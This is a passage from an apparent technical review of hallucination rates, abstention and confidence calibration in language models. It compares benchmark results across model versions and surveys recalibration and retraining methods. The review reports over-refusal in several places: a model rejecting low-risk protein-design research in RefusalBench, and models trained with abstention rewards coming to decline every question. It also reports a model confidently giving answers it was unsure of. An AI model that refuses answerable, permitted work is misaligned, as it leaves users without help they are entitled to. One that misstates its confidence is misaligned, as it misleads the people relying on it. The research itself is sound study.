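A change in model size would be a poor explanation for a change in hallucination rate between versions. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that accuracy on AA-Omniscience rises strongly with model size, but the hallucination rate does not.

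In the previous Gemini upgrade, by contrast, the model's knowledge improved, but it apparently remained inclined to guess when it didn't know the answer. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, another set of short factual questions, rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro already had a very high hallucination rate. *AA-Omniscience* (Artificial Analysis, 2025) put it at more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, which was 26% or 28% (the announcement gives both figures), so it was at least 78%.

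### OpenAI's models

The SimpleQA figures in the table come from Kalai and colleagues, who used them to illustrate their argument about scoring. The older o4-mini scored 2 percentage points higher on accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it answered three-quarters of the questions wrong. gpt-5-thinking-mini gave almost two-thirds fewer wrong answers because it declined half the questions.

With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the newer model still answered too often. Out of every 100 questions, it answered 48 and got 22 right, so it would have scored −4, whereas declining every question would have scored 0. The older model would have scored −51.

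This improvement doesn't seem to have carried over to all of OpenAI's later models. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026, had a hallucination rate of 92% on AA-Omniscience. GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% and was 4 points more accurate, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). The announcement says the newer model hallucinates half as much, which also holds for wrong answers as a share of all questions. If accuracy rose from 50% to 54%, for example, wrong answers would have fallen from 46% to about 23% of all questions.

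A model that only stops guessing should lose a few right answers, because some guesses are lucky. This may have happened with gpt-5-thinking-mini. GPT-6 Astra guessed less but got more answers right, so its knowledge or reasoning probably improved too. Its drop in wrong answers therefore reflects both greater ability and greater caution, and the published figures don't separate the two.

### Claude models that answer more often

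Anthropic's recent models have moved towards answering rather than abstaining. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that the model was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but made slightly more false factual claims. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* puts the model's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience at 50%, higher than its predecessor's, and attributes the increase to the model answering more often when uncertain.

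Anthropic also found "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. This resembles some of the probe experiments, where a model had information about its own uncertainty but didn't express it.

Claude Fable 5.1 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5.1 but has more safeguards. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 and found that accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2% and the hallucination rate from 63.6% to 72.6%.

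Although the rate rose by 9 points, wrong answers rose only from 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions. A firm that asks 10,000 such questions would get about 180 more right answers and 180 more wrong ones from the newer model. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, these cancel out, and the two models' scores were level. With a penalty of 3, the newer model would score 3.6 points lower per hundred questions. Whether the upgrade made the policy worse therefore depends on the penalty for a wrong answer.

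The change in abstention is also more certain than the change in accuracy. With 6,000 questions, each accuracy figure has a sampling error of about 1.2 points either way, which is not much smaller than the 1.8-point gain. The share of questions that got neither a right nor a wrong answer fell by 3.6 points, from 12.6% to 9.0%, which is well beyond sampling error.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports the same pattern in the company's own tests on the public portion of AA-Omniscience, run without web search. Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, was 0.57, slightly below Mythos 5's but within the error bars, and above every other Claude model's.

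Mythos 5.1 abstained less, but in Anthropic's simulated conversations it invented or misreported the contents of files and messages much less often than earlier models, and it was less likely to claim falsely that it had finished a task. A single "honesty" or "hallucination" score could therefore improve between versions while abstention on factual questions got worse.

### Cautious and bold models on the current test

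The newest scores come from version 1.1 of the benchmark. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, while Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a score of 46. These figures are enough to work out the rest:

| Version 1.1 | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

Fable 5.1 scores higher than Gemini 4 Carbon when wrong answers aren't penalized, but lower once the penalty exceeds about half a point per wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of roughly 35%.

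Google's models appear to have become more cautious since Gemini 3.1 Pro, but that model's 50% rate came from the original questions, so nobody has measured a fall from 50% to 11% on the same test. Much of the difference is probably real, because the rate excludes right answers, so removing easy questions should affect it less than it affects accuracy.

The model with the lowest hallucination rate doesn't necessarily have the best abstention policy. Gemini 4 Argon's rate is only 4%, but its score is outside the top three, so it got at most about 48% of the questions right and must have left about half without a full answer. It might have got some of those right had it answered fully, but the benchmark can't count them.

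### A released model is more than its weights

Users reach a commercial model through a system that may contain filters and other models. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its wider set of tests on Fable 5 in June, Anthropic's safeguards passed about 8% of the tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. Many of these tasks were scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. For Fable 5.1, the fallback models were Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and they produced about 4% of the output. Part of any difference between the results for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 could therefore come from the fallback models.

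In Anthropic's own comparison, Mythos 5.1, which doesn't fall back to other models, also abstained less than its predecessor, so the fallback system is unlikely to be the main reason for the drop. Fable 5.1 also wrote about 1.7 times as much output as Fable 5 at its highest effort setting, and longer reasoning might have changed how often it answered. The earlier experiments found no consistent effect of reasoning on abstention, so it isn't clear whether longer reasoning would have raised or lowered it.

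Scores also depend on how the test is run. Mythos 5.1's net score of 0.57 equals 57 on the benchmark's usual scale, but Fable 5.1, which has the same weights, scored about 43 in Artificial Analysis' tests. The choice of public questions may explain some of the gap, although scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models on version 1.1. Fallback models, effort settings and grading could also contribute.

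A model's score can change over time even when the same tester reports it. Fable 5 scored 40 in June, but the accuracy and hallucination rate published in September imply a score of about 43. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade its tests and noted a slight rise in scores, which may explain the difference. Comparisons between versions are most trustworthy when the same tester runs both models at the same time with the same settings.

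### Safety refusals

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a change between versions can depend on something outside the weights, though it compares safety refusals and so is only indirect evidence about abstention. It gave 19 models 141 requests for help with protein design, in sets of three with the same task but different targets, such as a human protein, a protein from tuberculosis bacteria and a bacterial toxin. Each model received every request five times, with the same system prompt.

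They measured how well refusals tracked risk with Youden's J, the share of risky requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. A model that refuses 80% of the risky requests and 20% of the harmless ones has a J of 0.60. If it still refuses 80% of the risky requests but now refuses 59% of the harmless ones, J falls by 65%, to 0.21.

Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than earlier Opus versions', and it was no better at identifying risky requests. This suggests that it over-refused by rejecting more low-risk research requests. The refusal rate alone would not have revealed this. Grok 4.20 had the highest J of all the models, 0.79, but ranked seventh by refusal rate.

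Weidener and colleagues doubt that the weights explain Anthropic's high refusal rates. Of the strict refusals from its models, 99.8% had the same reason code, which looks more like a few standard responses than a judgment about each request. Changing the system prompt also moved the refusal rates of the two Claude models they tested by at most 6.7 percentage points, compared with 27 to 87 points for three models from other companies. They attribute the high rates to the route through which users reach the model. If they are right, direct tests of the weights might show little change between versions, and retraining the model might not reverse the change that users saw.

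## Trials of recalibration with the weights left alone

Developers can often correct an abstention policy without retraining the model or knowing why the policy drifted. They measure how often the current model is right at each level of confidence, then change the rule for which answers reach users. This can work even for a commercial model whose weights they can't change, as long as they can get a confidence score for each answer.

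### The basic procedure

1. Collect fresh questions with known answers. They should resemble what users will ask, and the model should not have trained on them.
2. Put every question to the current model. If it declines, ask again with a prompt that doesn't allow it to decline.
3. Record the model's confidence in each answer and whether the answer is right.
4. Use one part of the data to fit the confidence scale and choose a threshold.
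5. Use the rest to check how many questions the model now answers and how many of those answers are wrong.

Step 2 is essential for a model that has learned to abstain. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the model declined 45 but could have got 15 of them right. A developer who recorded only the 55 answers would miss those 15, and so could detect under-refusal but not over-refusal.

The two usual ways to fit the scale are temperature scaling and Platt scaling. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number, or divides the raw scores behind the probabilities if there are several options. The developer picks the number that minimizes cross-entropy on the labelled questions. Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b:

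new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

A temperature of 2 lowers 95% confidence to 81% but leaves 50% unchanged. Platt scaling with a = 0.5 and b = −0.5 lowers 95% to 73% and 50% to 38%, so it can also correct a model that is overconfident around 50%.

### How many questions it takes

Checking the error rate usually takes more data than fitting the scale. Suppose about 10% of a model's answers are wrong, and a developer wants to estimate this rate to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence. The number of answers needed is

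1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 384

If the model answers only half of the questions, the check needs 768 questions, in addition to those used to choose the threshold. If the developer wants the same precision for each of ten subjects, the check needs ten times as many.

Showing that the error rate is below a limit is harder than estimating the rate. With 38 errors in 384 answers, the estimate is about 10%, but the true rate could easily be 12%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 10%, the developer could accept at most 28 errors in 384 answers, or about 7%. If there are no errors in 300 answers, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 1%, because a model with a 1% error rate would get all 300 right only about 5% of the time.

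### A trial with different kinds of question

In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) applied the procedure to Laya, a small model that picks one option from a list, for example to sort support tickets. They used 1,065 synthetic questions labeled by another language model.

Laya was overconfident by 22 percentage points on questions with 12 options and underconfident by 5 points on questions with three to five options. These errors partly cancelled out in its overall expected calibration error (ECE), which was only 0.073. Using a single temperature for all questions raised ECE to 0.173, because the two groups needed opposite corrections. Using a separate temperature for each type of question lowered it to 0.039.

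The separate temperatures needed few labels. Ten questions of each type were almost enough, while Platt scaling did better from about 40 upwards.

Khan and Misri then looked for the lowest cut-off that would keep errors to 10% of answers. They chose it on four-fifths of the questions, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with ten different splits of the data.

| Rule | Questions answered | Errors among answers | Divisions that met the 10% limit |
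|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off, original confidence | 6.9% | 13.0% | 0 of 10 |
| One cut-off, after a temperature for each question type | 46.3% | 10.5% | 0 of 10 |
| A cut-off for each question type, original confidence | 45.4% | 10.3% | 4 of 10 |

Using a separate temperature or cut-off for each question type brought nearly all the benefit. The last two rules narrowly missed the limit, which is unsurprising because they used the most lenient cut-off that passed on the fitting data and so had no safety margin.

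The corrections carried over only partly to new data. Average calibration error across question types fell from 0.143 to 0.073 when the fitting and test questions came from the same pool. When Khan and Misri held out a whole set of questions at a time, it fell only to 0.099.

They also found that developers shouldn't copy a correction from one version of a model to another, because the extra temperature needed for questions with three to five options ranged from 1.03 to 2.08 across 30 retrained versions of Laya.

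### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal methods add a safety margin when choosing the threshold, which provides a statistical guarantee. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, used conformal risk control, a method of this kind, to decide when Gemini Pro should say "I don't know". They scored each answer by sampling ten more answers to the same question and having the model judge how many agreed with the original.

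The developer first sets a limit α on wrong answers as a share of all questions. With n labelled questions, the method picks the lowest threshold at which

(wrong answers + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

Adding 1 counts the next, unseen question as if the model will get it wrong. With 999 questions and a limit of 5%, the threshold can let through up to 49 wrong answers, because (49 + 1) ÷ (999 + 1) is 5%.

The guarantee is weaker than it may sound because it limits wrong answers as a share of all questions rather than of the questions answered. If the model answered only 200 of the 999 questions and got 49 wrong, it would meet the limit even though about a quarter of its answers were wrong.

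Second, it holds on average over possible sets of labelled questions, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too lenient. To be 90% confident in a particular threshold, fixed in advance, a developer could let through only about 40 wrong answers instead of 49.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues report that the method kept wrong answers within the limit on two question sets. On the set with longer answers, it also abstained much less than methods based on the probability of the answer's text.

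The guarantee assumes that the labelled questions and the next question are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Further training breaks this assumption even if users keep asking the same kinds of question, because the old scores came from one model and the next score comes from another. The guarantee applies again if the developer rescores the labelled questions with the current model and refits the threshold, provided the model hasn't trained on those questions.

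### What happens when the old threshold stays

In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) measured the damage from keeping an old threshold. They fine-tuned five models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters on sequences of tasks, mostly multiple-choice or classification. For each question, a conformal threshold selected a set of plausible options meant to include the right one 90% of the time.

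With the old thresholds, the sets included the right option an average of 20.6 percentage points less often by the end of the sequences, while accuracy fell by only 5.4 points. Refitting a threshold for each task on 200 labelled questions reduced the 20.6-point drop to about 1.5 points.

In the paper's main example, a Pythia model was trained to judge sentiment. Its sets for MNLI, an unrelated task, then included the right option only 34% of the time, down from 87%, while its accuracy changed by 2 points. This exaggerates the contrast, because the model started at 30% accuracy on a task with three options and so had no real ability to lose. Llama 3 8B is a more convincing case. On the same sequence of tasks, the share of its sets that included the right option fell by 31 points, and its accuracy fell by 3.

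On another sequence, they compared several repairs for Llama 3 8B:

| Repair | Remaining shortfall in how often the sets included the right option |
|---|---|
| None | 33.1 points |
| One threshold, fitted only on the latest task | 12.8 points |
| A temperature for each task | 11.4 points |
| One threshold, fitted on all tasks so far | 5.6 points |
| A threshold for each task | 1.8 points |

A developer who refits only on recent data would therefore leave much of the problem unfixed for older subjects. Pooling all the data works better, but it guarantees only the average rate, so the sets could include the right option 95% of the time on one task and 85% on another. When each task had its own threshold, the shortfall was 4.8 points with 50 labelled questions per task and 0.6 points with 1,000.

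Mixing in 5% of the earlier training data cut the accuracy loss on this sequence from 8.3 to 1.7 points, but the old thresholds still fell short by 22.8 points. Stable accuracy therefore doesn't show that an old threshold is still valid.

These sets could be turned into an abstention policy by letting the model answer only when its set contains a single option. The next study also tested that rule.

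### Certifying thresholds again after further training

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) limited the share of answered questions that were wrong, which is closer to what most users care about. They had two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, choose from lists of options.

Learn-then-Test starts with the strictest threshold and moves towards more lenient ones. At each threshold, it calculates an upper bound on the error rate with 90% confidence. It stops when the bound exceeds the limit and uses the last threshold that passed. If none passes, the model abstains on everything.

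They first tested the thresholds on questions that differed from the calibration data, where the guarantee no longer applies. There were nine kinds of change and three training runs, so 27 tests for each model. With a limit of 10%:

| Rule | Tests over the limit, 0.6B model | Tests over the limit, 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the highest option probability | 15 of 27 | 5 of 27 |
| Threshold on a learned risk score | 5 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
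| Answer only if the conformal set has one option | 14 of 27 | 9 of 27 |

The first two rules were about equally good at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The learned score also accounted for the number of options, which probably helped a single threshold work across tasks. This fits the finding that Laya needed different corrections for questions with 3 and 12 options.

Saeed and colleagues then trained the models on new tasks and certified a separate threshold for each task, using 160 labelled questions held out from training. This trial tests recalibration after further training more directly than the others here, but it covers only one training run per model.

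| Questions answered / errors among answers | 0.6B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 64.5% / 11.6% | 85.7% / 4.7% |
| Banking77 (77 kinds of customer request) | 0% / – | 0% / – |
| Twitter-Fin (20 financial topics) | 1.2% / 40% | 7.3% / 27.3% |
| CLINC150 (15 kinds of request, or none of them) | 44.5% / 4.5% | 67.0% / 3.5% |

The models answered some questions in six of the eight cases and exceeded the 10% error limit in three of those six. Two of the three could be due to chance, because the 40% error rate comes from only 2 errors in 5 answers, and the 11.6% rate (30 errors in 258 answers) is compatible with a true rate of 10%. The third result, 6 errors in 22 answers, would happen only about 2% of the time if the true rate were 10%.

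The trained models got 89% and 96% of CLINC150 questions right, but with a threshold certified only on the original tasks, they declined every question. Certifying a threshold on CLINC150 itself removed much of this over-refusal while keeping errors well below the limit.

On Banking77, the models still declined every question, although they could get 56% and 68% of them right. The small sample may have contributed. Certifying a threshold at a 10% error limit with 90% confidence requires at least 22 answers, even if all of them are right. A threshold that lets through a tenth of the 160 questions yields only 16.

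Certifying a 5% error limit requires at least 45 error-free answers. In an earlier test with 400 certification questions, the method failed to find a usable 5% threshold in five of six runs. The models then had no violations on the shifted questions, mostly because they answered almost none of them.

### Recalibration without labels

Labelled questions can be expensive, especially in subjects such as medicine. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the pretrained model's confidence instead of labels. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory suggests this could work because pretraining tends to leave a model calibrated, while later training may not.

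The DACA method runs the pretrained model and the later model on the same unlabelled questions and keeps only those on which they choose the same answer. It then fits a temperature that brings the later model's probabilities as close as possible to the pretrained model's.

The questions on which the models disagree would distort the fit. On those, the pretrained model's confidence describes its own answer, not the later model's. Suppose there are two options, and the pretrained model gives the later model's choice a 30% chance. Raising the temperature can lower the later model's confidence to 50% but no further, so the best fit is an infinite temperature, which would erase all its confidence. (The paper states a version of this result for any number of options, but it doesn't always hold with more than two.)

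On medical exam questions, DACA greatly reduced the calibration error of Llama 3.1 8B after each stage of training:

| Training after pretraining | ECE before DACA | ECE after DACA |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.149 | 0.046 |
| SFT and DPO | 0.251 | 0.054 |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 0.252 | 0.060 |

The reference can be a different model's pretrained version. Luo and colleagues used the pretrained Gemma 3 12B to reduce GPT-4o's calibration error from 0.212 to 0.070. On a broad set of exam questions, DACA did slightly better than temperature scaling fitted on labelled data for three of four models, though the labelled sets were small.

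DACA leaves out the questions on which further training changed the answer, which is an important gap when tracking a capability boundary. Suppose the earlier and later models agree on 80 of 100 questions and get 75% of them right, but the later model gets only 50% of the other 20 right. If the later model is equally confident on both groups, DACA will set its confidence to about 75% on all 100 questions. The model will then be well calibrated on the first group but overconfident by 25 points on the second, and this error can't be detected from the unlabelled data. A small labelled sample of the disagreements could be used to check for it.

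Luo and colleagues also found that accuracy among the accepted answers was higher at every confidence cut-off after DACA. Lowering an overconfident model's scores usually has this effect by itself, because fewer answers clear any given cut-off, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that the model got better at choosing which questions to answer.

### Thresholds in the prompt or on a probe

A threshold written into the prompt would be the easiest kind to change, but the tests described earlier give little reason to expect models to follow the stated number exactly. The threshold had little effect on Moon's small models, GPT-4o abstained too often, and the larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested answered too often when the penalty for errors was high.

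A developer could instead try several values of the stated threshold on labelled questions and keep the one that gives the best results, whatever its nominal meaning. This requires a model whose abstention changes with the stated threshold, as Gemma 27B's did, and the developer would need to repeat the test after every change to the model. General instructions, such as *AbstentionBench*'s system prompt, and trained soft prompts, like the one Zhong and colleagues gave quantized models, can also help, but they don't let a developer set a particular error rate.

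*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies the threshold to the output of a probe, a small network that reads the model's activations at each token and estimates the chance that the final answer will be right. If the estimate falls below the threshold, the model stops and abstains, which also saves the compute needed to finish an attempt that is likely to fail.

On a set of Olympiad problems, Phi-3 got 16% right without abstaining. When the threshold made it abandon 90% of its attempts, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for the competing methods. That is about 6 right answers per hundred problems instead of 16, so this setting makes sense only if a wrong answer is much worse than no answer.

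Anyone can change this threshold without retraining the model. But the probe was trained on activations from one version of the model, so after further training of the model, the probe may need the realignment or refitting described earlier.

### What a new threshold can't repair

Raising a confidence threshold usually makes the remaining answers more accurate. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives the exact condition under which raising it never lowers their accuracy. For any two confidence levels a and b, with a below b, answers with confidence from a up to b must be no more accurate, on average, than answers at or above b.

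Suppose that after further training, a model gets 85% of its answers right when its confidence is between 80% and 90%, but only 70% when it is above 90%. Raising the cut-off from 80% to 90% would remove the more accurate answers and keep the less accurate ones. Before relying on a cut-off, a developer can check for this by sorting labelled answers into confidence bands and comparing their accuracy.

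Doku tested recommendation systems, online shops and hospital triage, so the results apply to language models only by analogy. In one test, a system predicted people's later film ratings from their earlier ones and based its confidence on how many ratings it had for each person and film. Declining the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence reduced the typical error from 1.027 to 1.021 rating points, but declining 25% raised it to 1.035.

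The same kind of score worked well when the uncertainty came from missing data about new users or films. The number of past ratings is a good measure of how much data a system has about someone, but not of whether their taste has changed. Doku argues that refitting the threshold can't solve this, because the score measures the wrong kind of uncertainty. Disagreement between five separately trained models worked better as a score, and declining the 25% of predictions with the most disagreement reduced the error from 1.024 to 1.001.

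Language models can have a similar problem. Before the smaller Qwen3 model was trained on Banking77 and Twitter-Fin, even the 5% of its choices with the highest confidence were wrong 30 to 60% of the time. No useful confidence threshold could have met a 10% error limit.

A threshold can also go out of date when the model stays the same but users ask different questions. Suppose 5% of a model's geography answers and 15% of its law answers are wrong. If it gives equal numbers of each, its overall error rate is 10%. If law grows to 80% of its answers, the overall rate rises to 13%, even though the error rate in each subject hasn't changed.

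Monitoring confidence may not reveal such a change. When Saeed and colleagues changed how often each option was the right one, monitors that tracked confidence or question content detected the change in at most 1% of trials. A simple comparison of how often the model chose each option detected it in 95 to 99%. A chatbot has no fixed list of options, but a developer could similarly track the subjects of the questions it receives.

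Changes in how people write can also make a correction less effective. When Khan and Misri put their test questions in capital letters, a correction fitted on normal text removed only 63% as much calibration error as one fitted on the capitalized text.

The last difficulty is abstention learned in the model's weights. A cut-off can reduce under-refusal by withholding answers, but it can't produce an answer the model declined to give. To reduce over-refusal, the developer has to repeat step 2 of the procedure during deployment. The system asks each declined question again with a prompt that doesn't allow refusal, then releases the answer only if its confidence is high enough.

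In the example of 100 questions, this would produce 45 more answers, 15 right and 30 wrong. The extra calls are worthwhile only if the confidence score separates the right answers from the wrong ones.

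## Trials of light retraining that measures the boundary again

Setting a new threshold does not change the model, so a model that refuses too often still needs a second call for every question it declines. A short round of training could correct the first reply instead, if the labels or rewards reflect what the model can answer now.

Suppose a model answered a question correctly one time in ten when the question was labelled "unknown", and now answers it correctly six times in ten. Training on the old label still teaches the model to say "I don't know". Sampling eight new answers from the current model would give about five correct ones, so training could reward the model for answering instead.

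Most of the methods below use fresh samples to measure the boundary again, though some update every weight and are light only because the training is short. Neither CRaFT, which drops labels likely to go out of date, nor neuron restoration, which aims to restore the original model's behaviour, measures the boundary again in this way.

### KARL

*KARL* measures the boundary during reinforcement learning with GRPO:

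1. The current model writes eight replies to a training question.
2. The question counts as solvable if at least one reply is right.
3. For a solvable question, a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" loses 1.
4. If no reply is right, "I don't know" earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1.
5. GRPO reinforces the replies that scored above the group's average, and training moves on to the next questions with the updated model.

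For the first half of training, half of the questions use a simpler reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This lets the model improve its answers before it learns to decline. In the second half, every question uses the reward above.

Counting a question as solvable when at least one of eight replies is right is a lenient standard. If a model always answers a question and is right 20% of the time, the question has an 83% chance of counting as solvable. With four replies the chance falls to 59%, and the trained model declined 57% of test questions, compared with 41% when eight replies were used. Using sixteen replies brought no further gain.

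The estimate also depends on how often the model already abstains. Suppose it is right 30% of the time when it answers a question. If seven of its eight replies are answers, the one abstention earns a point only when all seven are wrong, which happens 8% of the time, so training pushes the model to answer. If only one reply is an answer, the seven abstentions earn a point 70% of the time, so training pushes the model to abstain. Two models with the same knowledge could therefore end up with different policies. A model that abstains all eight times gets the same reward for every reply, so it learns nothing from the question, even if it could now answer it.

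KARL trained all the weights of two models in one pass over 19,200 questions from NaturalQuestions, a set of questions people typed into Google. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on other questions from the same set. The score in the last column includes a penalty for each wrong answer.

| Training | Right / wrong / declined | Score per 100 questions, penalty of 1 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% / 55.3% / 6.0% | −17 / −127 |
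| R-Tuning | 24.8% / 18.4% / 56.8% | 6 / −30 |
| Reward for accuracy only | 56.3% / 43.7% / 0% | 13 / −75 |
| TruthRL | 34.9% / 11.5% / 53.6% | 23 / 0 |
| KARL | 42.7% / 16.7% / 40.6% | 26 / −7 |

KARL scores highest with a penalty of 1, but TruthRL overtakes it once the penalty exceeds 1.5. On Qwen2.5-7B, TruthRL scores higher even with a penalty of 1 (7 against 2), although it declined 83% of the questions. KARL is far ahead on Qwen2.5-7B under the paper's own reliability score, which marks down heavy abstention.

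The paper's claim that the second stage turns wrong answers into abstentions without sacrificing accuracy holds relative to the original model. Compared with a run that stayed in the first stage throughout, wrong answers fell from 31.4% to 16.7%, but right answers also fell from 50.6% to 42.7%, so the model lost about one right answer for every two wrong ones it avoided.

Nobody retested the KARL model on the questions it declined, but the model trained only for accuracy offers a rough guide. If the KARL model could have matched that model, it would have answered about a third of the declined questions correctly. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, declining them as a group makes sense.

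In another experiment, the training questions were ones the original model got right about 90% of the time. The trained model abstained on only 0.5% of the test questions and got 51% wrong. A developer repairing a model could cause the same problem by reusing questions chosen for an older, weaker version.

In the other experiment, the whole first stage rewarded only accuracy. Abstention fell to zero and stayed there after the switch to KARL's reward, because the model never produced an "I don't know" for the reward to reinforce. A model that has stopped abstaining after ordinary RLVR might need some supervised examples of abstention before this method could help.

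### A fixed reward for abstaining

A simpler approach gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a fixed reward r for abstaining. It scores fresh replies from the current model, so the reward doesn't go out of date as "I don't know" labels do, though it doesn't estimate the boundary for each question. If the model has a chance p of being right, answering earns 2p − 1 on average, which is more than r when p is above (1 + r)/2.

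In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied r while training two small models with LoRA for at most 500 steps. The table shows results on medical entrance exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". The test set had only around 100 questions, so small differences mean little.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Granite 3.3 2B: right / wrong / declined | Qwen3 4B: right / wrong / declined |
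|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

The lack of abstentions at −0.5 is appropriate for that reward, since a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time. The two models differ sharply at higher rewards. Before training, and without the option to abstain, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right and Qwen 67.5%. Granite's average is below the last two thresholds, while Qwen's is above both, though only just above the last. This fits Bottman and Oblomkov's finding that a model switches to heavy abstention when abstaining earns a higher reward than answering an average question.

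Training didn't clearly make Qwen better at choosing which questions to answer. If a wrong answer loses 1 point and abstaining scores 0, the version trained at 0.3 would score about 38 points per hundred questions, the same as the untrained model when it could abstain. The training helps only if the penalty for a wrong answer is greater than 1.

On competition math, Granite almost never said "I don't know" before training, and reinforcement learning alone left its abstention rate at zero, much as in KARL's failed run. Jha and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the model on data in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. After reinforcement learning, it abstained on 39% of the problems and got 35% right, down from 46%.

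Surprisingly, labels based on the model's own mistakes worked less well on math than random labels, with 21% right and 34% wrong. But about 60% of the mistake-based labels were "I don't know", so the comparison doesn't show that random labels are better.

### Abstain-R1 and fixed labels

*Abstain-R1* also uses reinforcement learning, but its labels mark whether a question has an answer, not whether the model can give it. Its model, based on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained first on 4,600 worked examples and then on the Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM) data from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, with about 30% of the problems unanswerable.

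On an unanswerable problem, "I don't know" earns 0.3 points, plus 0.7 if the model correctly explains what is missing. On an answerable problem, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and "I don't know" earns −1. A model therefore scores better by guessing when a problem is answerable but far too hard for it, although abstention for lack of ability would require it to say "I don't know".

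Training raised refusals of unanswerable questions from 9% to 68%, while needless refusals rose only from 19% to 20%. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 49% to 57%. When trained without the −1 penalty for needless refusals, the model refused 82% of the unanswerable questions but also 36% of the answerable ones.

Much of the gain did not require training. Putting five examples in the original model's prompt raised refusals of unanswerable questions to 59%, with 23% needless refusals. An answer counts as a refusal only if it says "I don't know" in a particular format, so some of the improvement may come from learning the format.

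### When a model learns to abstain on everything

KARL's first stage exists because a fixed three-way reward can go badly wrong. In one of the paper's runs with TruthRL's reward, Llama came to decline every question and stopped learning. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how this can happen. Their analysis requires three conditions:

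- Answering every question would score less on average than abstaining on every question.
- The same few parameters influence the choice on all questions, so discouraging answers to hard questions also discourages answers to easy ones.
- The model chooses between answering and abstaining during training.

Suppose a model gets 90% of one kind of question right and 20% of another, and sees equal numbers of each. Abstaining scores zero.

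| Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for answering: 90% questions | 20% questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.60 | 0.10 |
| 4.5 | 0.45 | −3.40 | −1.48 |

With either penalty, the best policy is to answer the easy questions and decline the hard ones. But with a penalty of 4.5, the losses on hard questions outweigh the gains on easy ones, and the shared parameters move towards abstaining on both. In a simulation with these success rates and a fairly informative confidence signal, the best policy answered 47% of questions and the trained policy answered none. With a penalty of 1, the first condition fails and the collapse doesn't happen.

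The model then has trouble recovering because it learns about answering only when it answers. If it answers with probability s, and answering gains m points on average, the gradient that would make it answer more often is

s(1 − s) × m

For the 90% questions, with m = 0.45, the reward's pull is 0.11 when s is 0.5 but 0.000045 when s is 0.0001. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Che and colleagues prove that the pull from this penalty contains the same factor, s(1 − s), so it weakens along with the reward's and may not prevent the collapse.

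They confirmed this in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. On 500 easy questions held out from training, the median probability of answering fell from nearly 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model still got 94 to 97% right, so it was over-refusing. In a control run that removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the median stayed at nearly 100%.

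The collapse may not be permanent. In one run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 steps and then recovered on most of the easy questions. In all these runs, the model had to choose between two designated first tokens, one for answering and one for refusing, so the result may not hold exactly for models that abstain in their own words.

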